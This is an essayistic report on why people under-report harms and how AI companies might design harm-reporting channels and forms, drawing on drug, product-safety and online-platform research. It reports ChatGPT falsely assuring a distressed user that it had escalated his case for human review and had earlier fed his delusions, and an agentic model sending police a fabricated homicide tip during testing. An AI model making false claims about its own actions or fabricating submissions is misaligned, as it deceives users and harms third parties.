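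How many people say they reported a harm depends heavily on what they count as reporting. In a later Australian survey, *Consumers' knowledge and experiences of adverse drug reaction reporting in Australia* (Dedefo, Lim and colleagues, 2024), 145 of the 405 people who had experienced a side effect said they had reported it, most of them to a health professional. Only 22, about 5% of the 405, had told the national medicines regulator. The others may well have thought they had done their part, but their reports went further only if the professional passed them on, which Hazell and Shakir's figures suggest is unusual.

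Of the 254 people who had not reported their side effect, 39% thought it wasn't serious enough and 35% didn't know how to report it. Another 21 wrote that they had assumed their health professional would report it.

In *Barriers and enablers of adverse drug event reporting in South Africa* (2025), 58 medicine users who were not health professionals explained why they had not reported adverse drug events. Of these, 83% had assumed the problem would go away once they stopped the medicine, 78% didn't know where to report it, and 72% had read that it was a known side effect. The last reason could also deter reports to a deployer that publishes descriptions of known harms to help people recognise them. A reader who finds her own experience on the list may feel relieved and conclude that the company doesn't need to hear from her. Each description should therefore ask for reports of the harms it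 lists and explain that the company needs them to judge how common a harm is and whether a fix has worked.

Some patients also doubt that their symptoms count as a drug reaction, and others fear blame for taking the medicine incorrectly. Aslam, Abdul Majid and colleagues (2026) found both concerns in *Strengthening pharmacovigilance through patient reporting*, a review of 42 studies.

### What buyers do with a dangerous product

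Many people deal with a dangerous product by getting rid of it. *OPSS Product Safety and Consumers* (2025) reports a YouGov survey of 10,037 UK adults, carried out in spring 2025 for the Office for Product Safety and Standards, the UK's product regulator. Of the roughly 2,500 people who described a safety issue, 39% had thrown the product away or stopped using it without returning it, 15% had returned it for a refund or exchange, 14% had complained to the seller and 11% had done nothing.

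Throwing the product away protects the owner, but the manufacturer may never hear of the fault. The same can happen after a refund if the seller treats the matter as closed. One man in the accompanying focus groups got his money back very easily but wondered how often the same thing had happened to others and whether anyone had investigated properly.

YouGov asked the people who had done nothing why they hadn't acted. 30% said the issue wasn't important enough, 24% that acting would have made no difference, 18% that the problem had resolved itself, 16% that acting would have been too difficult, and 9% that they didn't know what to do. Only 268 people answered this question, and it excluded everyone who had thrown the product away without telling anyone.

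Some of the people a company most needs to hear from may not report because they blame themselves, though this is harder to measure. One in ten of those with a safety issue attributed it to misuse or mishandling. Of these, 39% had been physically hurt, compared with 25% of everyone with an issue. A focus-group participant argued that careless use wouldn't count as a safety issue for the company. Another said that products ought to withstand common mistakes. A deployer should adopt his view, because if thousands of people misuse a chatbot in the same way, the deployer can probably do something about it.

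*Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases* (Best and Andreasen, 1977) describes a 1975 survey of American households that found a similar reluctance to complain among shoppers. People voiced complaints about only a third of the problems they noticed, and they rarely took a dispute to anyone outside the business. When they did complain, they got a satisfactory result slightly more than half the time, so many of those who stayed silent may have been too pessimistic about their chances.

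People may complain about more than a third of serious problems. According to *Complaint as a problem solving mechanism* (1978), the interviewers came from an activist consumer group and had little training, and their probing seems to have made very minor defects look important. People have good reason not to complain about such defects, so including them would lower the measured share.

*When Consumers Complain* (Best, 1981), a later book based on a national survey and case studies, describes the emotional strain and financial cost of complaining, as well as intimidation and retaliation by sellers. Best also found that poorer consumers' low expectations could stop them from seeing a problem.

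### What users do about harmful posts

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, found a similar pattern online. *Nudging users to report potentially harmful online content* (2023) reports that six in ten users had come across potentially harmful content in the previous four weeks, but only two in ten had reported the last such item they saw. Ofcom attributes this to some people not knowing how to report, some thinking it makes no difference, and some thinking it is somebody else's responsibility, but doesn't say how common each reason is. Some of the people who didn't report were also not harmed, because a person can recognise a video as potentially harmful without being hurt by it.

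People often react without reporting. In Ofcom's experiment with a mock video platform, up to 27% of participants clicked "dislike" on the harmful videos, but 98% of those who had to open a menu to find the report option reported nothing. People who click a dislike button, which is similar to a chatbot's thumbs-down, may feel that they have already told the company.

People who are harassed may block the harasser instead of filing a report, because blocking takes a few seconds and solves their own problem. Someone who reports a harasser also has to worry that the harasser will guess who reported them.

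### Which reasons carry over to chatbots

The table compares the reasons across the three systems. The surveys asked different people different questions, so only large differences between the percentages are meaningful. The last column is a judgement based on how chatbots work.

| Reason for silence | Medicines (patients) | Consumer products | Online platforms | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know how or where to report | 35% (Dedefo and colleagues); 78% in the South African survey | 9% didn't know what to do | Yes, no figure (Ofcom) | Probably stronger |
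| Harm seemed too minor | 39% (Dedefo and colleagues) | 30% | No evidence here | Similar, and stronger for gradual harms |
| Reporting would change nothing | Yes, no figure (Aslam and colleagues) | 24% | Yes, no figure (Ofcom) | Probably stronger |
| Too much effort | 4–17% (Costa and colleagues) | 16% | No evidence here | Depends on the form |
| Somebody else's job | 8% wrote this in (Dedefo and colleagues) | No evidence here | Yes, no figure (Ofcom) | Takes a new form |
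| Doubt about the cause, or self-blame | Yes, no figure (Aslam and colleagues) | Some in focus groups | No evidence here | Probably stronger |
| Problem was over, or soon would be | 83% in the South African survey | 18% | No evidence here | Similar |
| Fear of retaliation | No evidence here | Yes, no figure (Best) | Plausible | Takes a new form |

Not knowing where to report is probably a bigger obstacle for chatbot users than for patients. A patient in Britain can use the Yellow Card scheme for any medicine, but a chatbot user has to find the right route for each product, and some of those routes ask for a link or for the law that was broken. A user who doesn't know about any of these routes would also have to guess that the company wants to hear about harms such as a lost job or a month without sleep.

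People harmed by an AI product are probably also less sure of the cause than people harmed by a drug. A patient who gets a rash two days after starting a new pill has fairly good reason to suspect the pill, and can stop taking it to see whether the rash clears. The man who stopped taking his medication can't find out what he would have done without the conversation. Earlier interviews also showed that people who have recovered from chatbot delusions tend to call themselves stupid.

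Users have some reason to think a report would change nothing. OpenAI left nearly all of the campaigners' test reports unanswered, and some users of AI companions were treated no better. Someone who has already stopped using the chatbot also has little to gain personally, since she isn't asking for a refund and a fix would come too late for her. Her remaining motive is to protect other people, which Aslam and colleagues found was a consistent reason for patients to report. That motive can outweigh the effort only if she believes somebody will act.

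The belief that reporting is somebody else's job probably takes a different form among chatbot users than among patients. Patients expect their doctor to report the harm. Chatbot users usually have no doctor to do this, but they may assume that the company can see the conversation and has therefore already noticed the harm, even though transcripts rarely show it.

Fear of retaliation also changes, because a chatbot can't take revenge but the company can close the user's account or alter a companion she loves. This kind of fear led James to hide his project from OpenAI. A person who reports harm from an AI companion may be asking the company to change her only remaining relationship.

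People may be less complacent about AI products than about products in general. In the YouGov survey, 71% of UK adults agreed that products sold in the country are generally safe because of regulations. But 30% said that an "AI-enabled" label would make them less likely to buy a product, and only 14% said more likely. People who distrust AI may be quicker to suspect that it caused a harm, although the people with the strongest distrust probably use it least.

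Some of Inman's reasons apply to professionals but not to chatbot users, who have no patients to feel guilty about and no case series to publish. Similar reasons can still deter people who would report on someone else's behalf. A therapist who recommended a chatbot to a client may fear a complaint, and a parent who installed an app for a lonely child may feel too guilty to report that it harmed the child.

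### What a deployer can change

A deployer can address many of these reasons through the design of the channel. It can make the entry point easy to find, including for people who have deleted their accounts, and say explicitly that it wants to hear about harms that seem small, uncertain, already known or partly the user's own fault. That wording takes almost no effort to add and addresses several of the most common reasons. The deployer can also promise that a report will not lead to a ban or a change to the user's companion, if it can keep that promise. Replying to people who report is harder because the reply has to be true, and a deployer that never acts on reports can't honestly tell users that reporting makes a difference.

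A deployer's reporting channel can do little about other reasons for not reporting. Some people want to forget what happened, and some are still too ill to write about it. Others distrust technology companies, or have learned from experience not to expect much from any company. An independent channel or a proxy reporter may work better for them than any channel associated with the deployer.

Even the reasons that look changeable have been hard to change. García-Abeijon and colleagues describe doctors' attitudes as potentially modifiable, but those attitudes had barely changed in more than a decade. Workshops and lectures increased reporting only temporarily. There is hardly any evidence either way for patients. Costa and colleagues cite a review of 28 studies of attempts to increase reporting, and only one of those studies was aimed at patients.

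Easier tools seem to help. Dedefo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of seven studies in which digital tools doubled the rate of reporting compared with older methods. But doubling a rate of 6% would still leave 88% of reactions unreported.

In the invented example, if all 25 people who blame the chatbot knew where to report, and the shares continuing through the later steps stayed the same, the deployer would expect about five reports instead of two. If better wording and honest replies also doubled the share who decide to report, it would expect about ten. The real gains would probably be smaller, because people who find a hidden form tend to be determined, and people who learn of it from a notice may be less willing to use it.

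### Whose harms stay hidden

The evidence suggests that education and income affect how likely people are to report harm. This makes under-reporting a more serious problem, because the deployer hears of fewer cases and may also be misled about who is being harmed.

Three studies in Costa and colleagues' review found that better-educated patients were more likely to report, and none found the opposite. Single studies found the same for people with higher incomes, people of a higher social grade and city residents. These studies partly measured what people said they would do, so the gap in actual reports may be larger or smaller. Dedefo and colleagues found no significant difference by education, but nearly two-thirds of their respondents had a degree, so their survey could easily have missed one.

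Money also affects whether people know what to do. Among YouGov respondents who took no action over an unsafe product, 15% of those struggling on their income said they didn't know what to do, compared with 6% of those coping. The numbers behind this comparison are small, but Best and Andreasen also found that a household's status influenced whether people noticed problems and whether they acted on them.

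Age has no consistent effect on reporting. Two of the studies in Costa and colleagues' review found that older patients reported more, and one found that younger patients did. With consumer products, 38% of people aged 18 to 29 had experienced a safety issue, compared with 20% of those over 65. Among those who had experienced one, 14% of the younger group did nothing about it, compared with 9% of the older group. A company that judged by complaints alone would underestimate how often young people have problems with its products.

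A deployer can miss a harm because the people affected by it rarely report. Suppose that a chatbot harms 100 graduates in one way and 100 people who left school early in another, equally serious way, and that the deployer investigates any harm with at least three reports. If each graduate independently has a 4% chance of reporting, the chance of an investigation is about 77%. If each early school-leaver has a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of an investigation is about 8%.

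Proxy reporters could narrow this gap, but they may widen it instead. Aslam and colleagues describe studies from Brazil and Tanzania suggesting that people with little access to health care hear less about reporting. Someone who confides in a free chatbot because she can't afford a therapist also has no therapist who could notice that she is getting worse and report it.

A deployer rarely knows its users' education or income, and asking on the report form would lengthen it. It usually knows their language, their country and whether they pay. If 20% of conversations but only 2% of harm reports are in Spanish, the channel is probably failing Spanish speakers, though the product may instead be safer in Spanish. The deployer can find out by asking a sample of them.

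## Entry points and report forms

To report a harm, a person has to find the entry point, open it and complete the form. The strongest evidence on how design affects reporting comes from an Ofcom trial that tested ways to increase reporting on a mock video platform. In one of the trial's four groups, the report option was hidden, and 98% of people in that group reported nothing.

### The Ofcom trial

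The research agency Kantar Public ran the trial (Ratajczak, Yang and colleagues, 2022, *Ofcom online trials*). It recruited 2,400 UK adults who had used a video-sharing platform in the past year and randomly assigned about 600 to each version of the mock platform. Everyone saw six short videos in random order and could skip any. Three were neutral, such as a recipe for vegan pancakes. The other three were legal but potentially harmful: vaccine misinformation, a racist fight on the London Underground and a homophobic clip.

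In the first version, the report option sat in a menu behind three dots, as it does on many real platforms. The second version had a visible flag beside the "like" and "share" buttons. The third had the flag and a prompt asking anyone who disliked or commented on a video whether they wanted to report it as well. The fourth had the flag, the prompt and a shorter, plainer list of reasons for reporting. After the main trial, Kantar asked everyone to report one more video, which showed children fighting.

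| Version | Reported at least one harmful video | Reported the extra video when asked | Reported it in a correct category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden option | 2% | 26% | 12% |
| Flag | 6% | 42% | 19% |
| Flag and prompt | 22% | 58% | 22% |
| Flag, prompt and shorter list | 21% | 55% | 48% |

The prompt increased the number of reports by far the most. Ofcom's *Behavioural insights for online safety* (2022) suggests that people were using the dislike and comment buttons as substitutes for reporting. About a quarter of participants pressed dislike on each harmful video, so the prompt could redirect many people to reporting.

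Ofcom found no fall in accuracy as reports increased. In the main trial, participants reported and correctly categorised 1% of the harmful videos with the hidden option and 7% with the flag and prompt. But this measure can rise just because people report more, as they did with the prompt. The share of reports in a correct category is a stricter measure. For the extra video, that share works out at about 46% with the hidden option, 38% with the flag and prompt, and 87% with the shorter list, which made the reports more useful.

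People hardly ever reported the neutral videos. The first three groups filed two such reports each and the fourth filed 12, out of about 1,800 opportunities per group. Ratajczak and colleagues considered these numbers too small to compare. Almost everyone who started a report finished it, and participants abandoned only five reports of harmful videos in the whole trial. Choosing a reason for reporting a video is much quicker than describing a bad month with a chatbot, so more people will probably abandon a form for reporting AI harms.

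The trial has other limits. Participants knew they were in a study, and Ofcom warns that some may have reported content because it seemed the right thing to do. They used the platform only once, whereas people who see a prompt every day may learn to ignore it. For ethical reasons, Kantar left out videos about subjects such as self-harm. Ofcom therefore treats the results as evidence of the direction of the effects and is cautious about their size.

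Almost all (98%) of the participants with the hidden option didn't use it, even though they had just learned where it was. Before the trial began, Kantar showed all participants how their version worked and let them practise with it.

### A prompt after a thumbs-down

A chatbot's thumbs-down button is in much the same position as the dislike button in the trial. In ChatGPT it already leads to a report option, but only for users who recognise their experience as a "Safety or Legal concern". An equivalent of Ofcom's prompt would ask directly:

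> Did this answer, or your use of the chatbot, hurt you or someone else?

The choices could be "Yes", "I'm not sure" and "No". The first two would open the harm form, with the conversation already linked, and "No" would lead to the usual list of quality complaints. Ofcom asked users whether the video violated the community guidelines. A chatbot's prompt should not mention rules, because people can know they were hurt without knowing whether the chatbot broke a rule.

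The prompt would annoy people if it followed every thumbs-down. Ofcom suggests using prompts where the content is riskier or the users are more vulnerable, such as under-18s. A deployer could show the prompt only after conversations on personal subjects such as health and relationships, and at most once a month to each user. To test for fatigue, which Ofcom couldn't measure, it could also show the prompt more often to a random group of users and compare the numbers of reports after three months.

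A prompt after a thumbs-down would still miss many of the most serious cases. Claude users who had adopted false beliefs gave those conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average, so the prompt would rarely reach them while they held the belief. It might be better to ask about harm later, when a user cancels a subscription, deletes an account or removes an AI companion. This would reach some people who have recently realised that something went wrong and will soon be much harder to contact. However, many people leave for ordinary reasons, and no trial like Ofcom's seems to have tested a question about harm at that point.

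### Reporting to the chatbot itself

Some people report the harm by telling the chatbot, as Allan Brooks, a Canadian user, tried to do in 2025. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of Brooks's conversations, with his permission. For nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged him to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet.

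When Brooks realised what had happened, he wrote that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Brooks doubted this and asked if it was true. ChatGPT assured him that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that ChatGPT had manually triggered another. A few hours later he asked for the status of his report, and ChatGPT told him the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

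ChatGPT had no basis for these claims. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't send a conversation for human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged it. Adler describes another distressed man whom ChatGPT misled in this way. The man, who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025, had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm, saying he feared for other users and offering full transcripts. After an automated screening message, OpenAI sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing what it remembered. He objected that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for his case to go to the safety or legal team. OpenAI replied that chatbots make mistakes and suggested he give problematic answers a thumbs-down. He tried again with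 files of excerpts, but OpenAI still didn't engage with the details.

A less persistent user would have stopped after ChatGPT's first promise. A false confirmation does more damage than a refusal, because the user believes the report has arrived and has no reason to look for the real form. The deployer also has no record of the attempt. Every assistant should therefore be able to file a report or direct the user to a channel that works.

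The assistant can file reports if the deployer connects it to the reporting system. When a user asks to report something, the assistant opens the form, and the user checks the contents and presses "Send". The page then displays a reference number from the reporting system, so the model can't invent one. The report should contain the user's own words, because a summary written by the product that misled the user could also mislead the analysts. If the deployer doesn't build this connection, the assistant should say plainly that it can't contact the company and give a link to the form.

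The help pages for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude direct people to buttons, forms or an email address rather than to the chatbot. Adler recommends giving each chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. The tests should include requests to report harm, and some of these should come at the end of very long conversations, as Brooks's did. If 3,000 independent test requests produced no false promises, the rule of three would suggest that the true rate of false promises is below about 1 in 1,000.

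### Friction as a barrier and as a filter

Friction is anything that makes reporting slower or harder, such as extra clicks or warnings. In October 2025, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding against the reporting tools on Meta's Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). In a statement quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the Commission said that Meta's tools for reporting illegal content seemed to impose "several unnecessary steps" and to use deceptive designs known as dark patterns. The Commission also announced a preliminary finding against TikTok, but that one concerned researchers' access to data.

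Meta denied breaking the rules but negotiated (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made Meta's promised changes legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that users will reach Meta's reporting tools in two clicks instead of the current 11 to 20. Meta will fill in names and web addresses for logged-in users, who will choose from common categories such as fraud instead of giving a legal explanation. Meta will also remove language that the Commission called emotionally manipulative, including suggestions that people consult a lawyer before reporting.

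These accounts don't include the number of reports lost because of the old design, but even small losses at each click add up. If 5% of people gave up at each click, 90% would get through two clicks, 57% through 11 and 36% through 20. Several of Meta's changes would also suit AI companies. OpenAI's web form, for example, still asks people who report illegal content to name the specific law if they can.

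Three days after the settlement, the European Commission made a separate preliminary finding about scam advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) includes the charge that Meta gave users inadequate tools for reporting these advertisements, and proposes that users be able to report large numbers of suspected scams easily. Chatbot users have a similar need when a harm is spread over fifty conversations, because few people will file a separate report for each one.

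The argument for keeping some friction is that it discourages careless and malicious reports. Platforms have told Ofcom that they worry about easier reporting for this reason. Participants in the trial made few reports about neutral videos, which is reassuring about careless reports. The trial provides little evidence about malicious ones, because the participants had no grudge against anyone in the videos.

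A hypothetical example shows the trade-off for a chatbot. Suppose users give a million thumbs-down ratings a week, and 1,000 of these follow a real harm. The deployer uses a prompt to ask each user whether they were hurt, and 20% of the harmed users and 1% of the others say yes. The deployer then receives 200 reports from harmed users and about 10,000 from others, so only about 2% of the reports concern a real harm.

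Now suppose the deployer asks everyone who says yes to describe what happened in a sentence. If 30% of the harmed users and 90% of the others give up at this point, about 1,140 reports remain, of which 140 (12%) are real. The extra question makes the reports much easier to sort but loses 60 real ones. This could be worthwhile if nobody would otherwise have time to read 10,000 reports. The deployer can also keep the roughly 9,050 "yes" answers that have no description, linked to their conversations, and look at a sample of them, although only about 1 in 150 would involve a real harm.

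Making a report form harder to complete is a useful filter only if it stops a larger share of unfounded reports than of real ones. Asking "What happened?" probably does that, since a harmed person can answer it and someone who tapped "yes" by accident won't bother. A ten-page form is likely to have the opposite effect, because a harmed person who has barely slept for a week will struggle with it more than someone pursuing a grudge. Limiting the number of reports per hour from one source would do more against organised abuse, and most harmed people would never notice the limit.

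### How a form can miss AI harms

A form can also lose information from the people who complete it, as reports on medical devices that use AI show. US rules require manufacturers, importers and health facilities to report certain medical device problems to the FDA. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to a set of 823 AI devices.

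The FDA's system classifies each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death. About 91% of the reports were malfunctions. Only two were deaths, both of people who used a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app, and neither report attributed the death to the device. A report about software that analyses heart scans was classified as an injury, although the manufacturer found that an analyst had made the mistake. A single label had to cover both what happened to the patient and the device's role in it, which are separate questions.

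Many AI problems don't fit the idea of a malfunction. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. The prediction may have been sound, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its predictions are badly wrong, but no report about a single patient would show this. The reporting system also misses products that doctors find useless and ignore.

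Basic facts were often missing as well. The date of the event was missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 22% of device reports overall. The reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. The location of the event was missing from every AI report, but it was also missing from 90% of device reports overall, so AI can't be the main reason. Two products accounted for 63% of the AI reports, so the habits of a few manufacturers may explain part of the difference. Some manufacturers tried to get the missing details later, but users refused to help or didn't reply.

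More detailed categories wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the international coding scheme for device problems has 27 top-level categories, only one of which covers software, including AI. A chatbot user choosing from such a list would probably do no better than the people in Ofcom's trial who had the longer list of reasons. Trained analysts can apply detailed codes after a report arrives.

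A form should start with "What happened to you?" because starting with "What went wrong with the product?" would repeat the FDA's difficulty. A separate question could ask what part the reporter thinks the chatbot played, with "I don't know" among the answers.

### What the form should contain

Drug regulators require only four things in a valid report, which are an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. Other information is useful but optional. A detail such as the patient's age or sex can be enough to make the patient identifiable, and the reporter doesn't have to prove that the medicine caused the reaction.

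Forms designed for AI incidents tend to ask for more information. The sample form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) covers psychological, financial and reputational harm, among other types, and asks how people were using the system, which may differ from its intended use. It also asks for details that an engineer could probably provide but a parent couldn't: the model's name, version and release date, and how the organisation had deployed it.

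The deployer can supply most of the technical details itself. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which audits existing report forms, separates the information a form requests from what the recipient collects automatically. The specification below uses the same distinction and adapts the four elements of a medicine report.

| Field | Who supplies it | Needed to submit? |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, in the reporter's own words | Reporter | Yes |
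| Who was harmed, and their approximate age | Reporter | Yes, but the age can be left blank |
| Which product was involved | Deployer if the reporter is signed in, otherwise reporter | Yes, but "I don't know" is an answer |
| A way to contact the reporter | Reporter | No, a reference code can replace it |
| Whether the harm came from one answer or from use over time | Reporter | No |
| When use began, when the problem began, and typical hours a day | Reporter, with help from account records | No |
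| Consequences, such as medical treatment, lost work or lost money | Reporter | No |
| Relevant conversations | Deployer, with the reporter's consent | No |
| Model version, memory and other settings | Deployer | No |

The main difference from the medicine rules is that a report can have a reference code instead of an identifiable reporter. The code lets the person return to answer questions without giving a name, which matters most for harms people are ashamed of.

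#### Describing weeks of use

Most current channels start from a single answer or link, so the form should ask early whether the report concerns one answer or use over time. Someone who chooses "over time" should see a simple timeline instead of a request for the harmful message. They could mark roughly when they started using the chatbot, when they or somebody else first noticed a change, and any dated events, such as a hospital stay. The form should accept rough dates such as "around Easter" because they still help narrow the search, and Babic and colleagues' study shows how often an event date is missing altogether.

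#### Attaching conversations

The main advantage of a deployer's channel over outside collections of incident reports is access to transcripts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases of AI incidents rely on published or voluntarily submitted information, and lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools the system used. The deployer often has all of these.

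The deployer should ask for permission before anyone reads a private conversation as part of a report. The form should show what the deployer would receive, who would read it and how long they would keep it. Permission to investigate shouldn't include permission to train a model on the conversation. People should be able to submit a report even if they refuse permission or have deleted the conversation.

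Choosing conversations one by one works for reporting a single bad answer, but not for a case like Brooks's, whose transcripts are longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. He would need a way to share everything between two dates and mark a few passages that seemed important. Once he agrees, the deployer should also stop automatically deleting those conversations, because an investigator may not reach the report for weeks.

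#### Recording the model version

Few users know which version of a model they talked to, and the version can change without their noticing. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, so a report that said only "ChatGPT, late April 2025" could concern either the updated model or the previous one. The account records would show which one it was. For a harm that built up over months, the deployer should record every version the person used, with dates, and any changes to other features. Analysts could then check suspicions like Micky Small's about ChatGPT's memory.

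### Reporting without an account

This automatic help works only if the reporter is signed in, and many people who need to report can't sign in. The woman in the fabricated image never had an account. Others have deleted their accounts or are writing about a relative's use of the product.

AI agents, which act on websites as well as answering questions, can also harm people who have never used the product. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. No customer was involved, because Anthropic was running a test in which the model invented and performed tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police tip form.

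Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes from the company's account. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

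The police said the tip went to spam and nobody passed it on for investigation. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September. The police called the delay unacceptable. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted investigators' time or given the victim's family false hope.

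A reporting form wouldn't have caught this case, since the police didn't know there was anything to report. If a detective had read the tip and suspected that an AI wrote it, he would have had no account or transcript and no idea which company to contact, but a deployer could search its logs for the tip's text, the time it arrived and the address of the web page, all of which he would have had.

The public form should therefore accept evidence of this kind, including images and links, and let the reporter say "I don't know which product it was". It should be easy to find with a search engine and work without a sign-in. Open access will attract some spam, which the deployer can reduce by limiting repeated submissions and running a simple check that the sender is human. If the product belongs to another company, the deployer could ask the reporter for permission to forward the report there.

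Deployers can also make their agents easier to trace. An agent that fills in a form on someone else's website could state that an AI system wrote the message and give the address of the deployer's reporting page. Recipients who see the message would then know where to report a problem.

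## Harms people are ashamed to report

A form that is easy to find and quick to complete helps people who are unsure or busy. It helps less when the report would reveal something the person has told nobody, because she may fear the consequences of that disclosure more than she hopes for a correction.

### What people fear will happen

The most obvious fear is that reporting the harm means exposing something private. A woman who wants a fabricated sexual image of herself taken down has to show a stranger at the company where to find it, and someone harmed by an AI companion has to reveal their relationship with it.

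Other people expect not to be believed. Someone reporting a delusion he has recovered from has to admit that he was recently badly wrong about reality, and still ask to be believed about the chatbot. Sexual harassment by a chatbot is hard to believe because few people know it happens. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) describes AI companions that start sending users unwanted sexual messages. Its review of more than 2,300 studies found only 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls.

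According to McGlynn and colleagues, the terms of service of xAI and Character.AI make users responsible for what the chatbots produce, so a user who reports that a role-play turned into a rape scene may seem to be admitting misuse. She could lose her account, and she may also worry about the police. The same researchers argue that existing offences in England and Wales could apply to some abusive role-plays, although they think prosecutions are unlikely.

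People who have harmed themselves or considered suicide may fear that reporting this will lead to police coming to their home or to being hospitalized against their will. A deployer can't rule this out, because it may have to act when a life is in immediate danger. Before the first question, it can explain when staff would contact emergency services. Some people will stop reading at that point, but otherwise they would learn this only after reporting.

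### Computers, paper and human interviewers

Survey researchers have studied the effects of shame for decades because they need honest answers about sex, drugs and violence. Turner, Ku and colleagues cite one estimate of underreporting, in which women's answers in face-to-face interviews accounted for only 35% of the abortions performed in the United States.

In a study published in 1998, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,690 respondents in a US survey of adolescent males to either fill in a paper questionnaire or listen to recorded questions and answer on a computer. Estimates of sex between males, injection drug use and sexual contact with people who inject drugs were at least three times as high in the computer group.

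*Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* describes a laboratory experiment in which 235 respondents all heard the same voice. It came from a human interviewer in the room, a computer with no face on the screen, or one of two animated faces. On ten questions, the human interviewer and the faceless computer got different results, generally with more disclosure to the computer. For most of those questions, people also disclosed more to the faceless computer than to either animated face. This is a reason for deployers to be cautious about adding a friendly character to a report form.

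*Effect of data-collection method on reporting of common mental disorder symptoms* (Simms, Kanengoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial with 1,240 health workers in Zimbabwe. On some days the workers answered on a tablet with headphones, and on others they ticked boxes on paper and handed the sheet to a research assistant, who scored it immediately. Of those who had ever had a live-in partner, about 40% reported partner violence on the tablet, compared with just over 20% on paper. The researchers found no clear difference for sexual or severe physical violence, but few people reported either, so the trial may have been too small to detect one.

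Computers don't always increase disclosure. In *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting*, 368 adolescents in Minnesota answered on computers or on paper, and those using paper disclosed more. Among the computer users, those sitting very close to other students disclosed least. The review *Increasing disclosure of school-related gender-based violence* also found mixed results for more anonymous methods.

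Privacy from people nearby may matter more than whether a machine or a person receives the report. A chatbot user may share a laptop with the partner or parent she is writing about. The report form should not appear in her chat history, should send no email unless she asks, and should have a button that closes the page at once.

Offering a choice of routes may help more than finding the best one. *Effectiveness of ICT-based intimate partner violence interventions*, another review, describes a study in which researchers screened 250 women for partner violence both by computer and in person. Of these, 85 disclosed it to the computer and 67 to a health professional, including 60 who did both. Together the two routes identified 92 women, of whom 25 told only the computer and 7 told only the professional.

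### Would people confide in a second chatbot?

A chatbot can ask follow-up questions that a fixed form can't, so a deployer might want one to take harm reports. The best-known evidence in favour is a 2014 experiment by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, reported in *It's Only a Computer*. They recruited 239 people through Craigslist to talk with an animated interviewer about their health, including questions such as how easily they slept. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer, and told the others that a colleague in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. What they told each participant did not depend on whether a computer or a person was really in control.

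Participants who believed that only a computer was involved reported less fear of judgement (an average score of 16.5, compared with 18.6) and made less effort to look good. Who was really in control made no difference to either result. One participant who thought people were listening said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." But the researchers didn't measure how much people revealed. They also excluded more than a third of the participants, many for failing a check on whether they had believed what they were told.

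The finding is hard for a deployer to apply, because its staff have to read harm reports and letting people think otherwise would be lying. Gratch and colleagues describe an older survey technique that could help. Respondents wrote their answers on a separate sheet and sealed it in an envelope, and they were more honest even though they knew somebody would eventually read it. A report page could truthfully tell people that nobody is watching them type and that a small team will read the report later.

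In a newer experiment, by contrast, people were less willing to disclose to a chatbot than to a doctor. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 adults to imagine a mental health consultation. Everyone read the same conversation, which ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 when the conversation was with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor by text and 3.85 with a chatbot.

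The difference between the two text versions was small enough to be chance, and many people who texted with the doctor thought they had been chatting with a machine. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people prefer talking in person to using a screen than that they prefer doctors to chatbots. It also involved no real disclosures.

In interviews for *A Conditional Companion* (2026), several people with mental health disorders who used chatbots for support described telling a chatbot things they had kept from a therapist.

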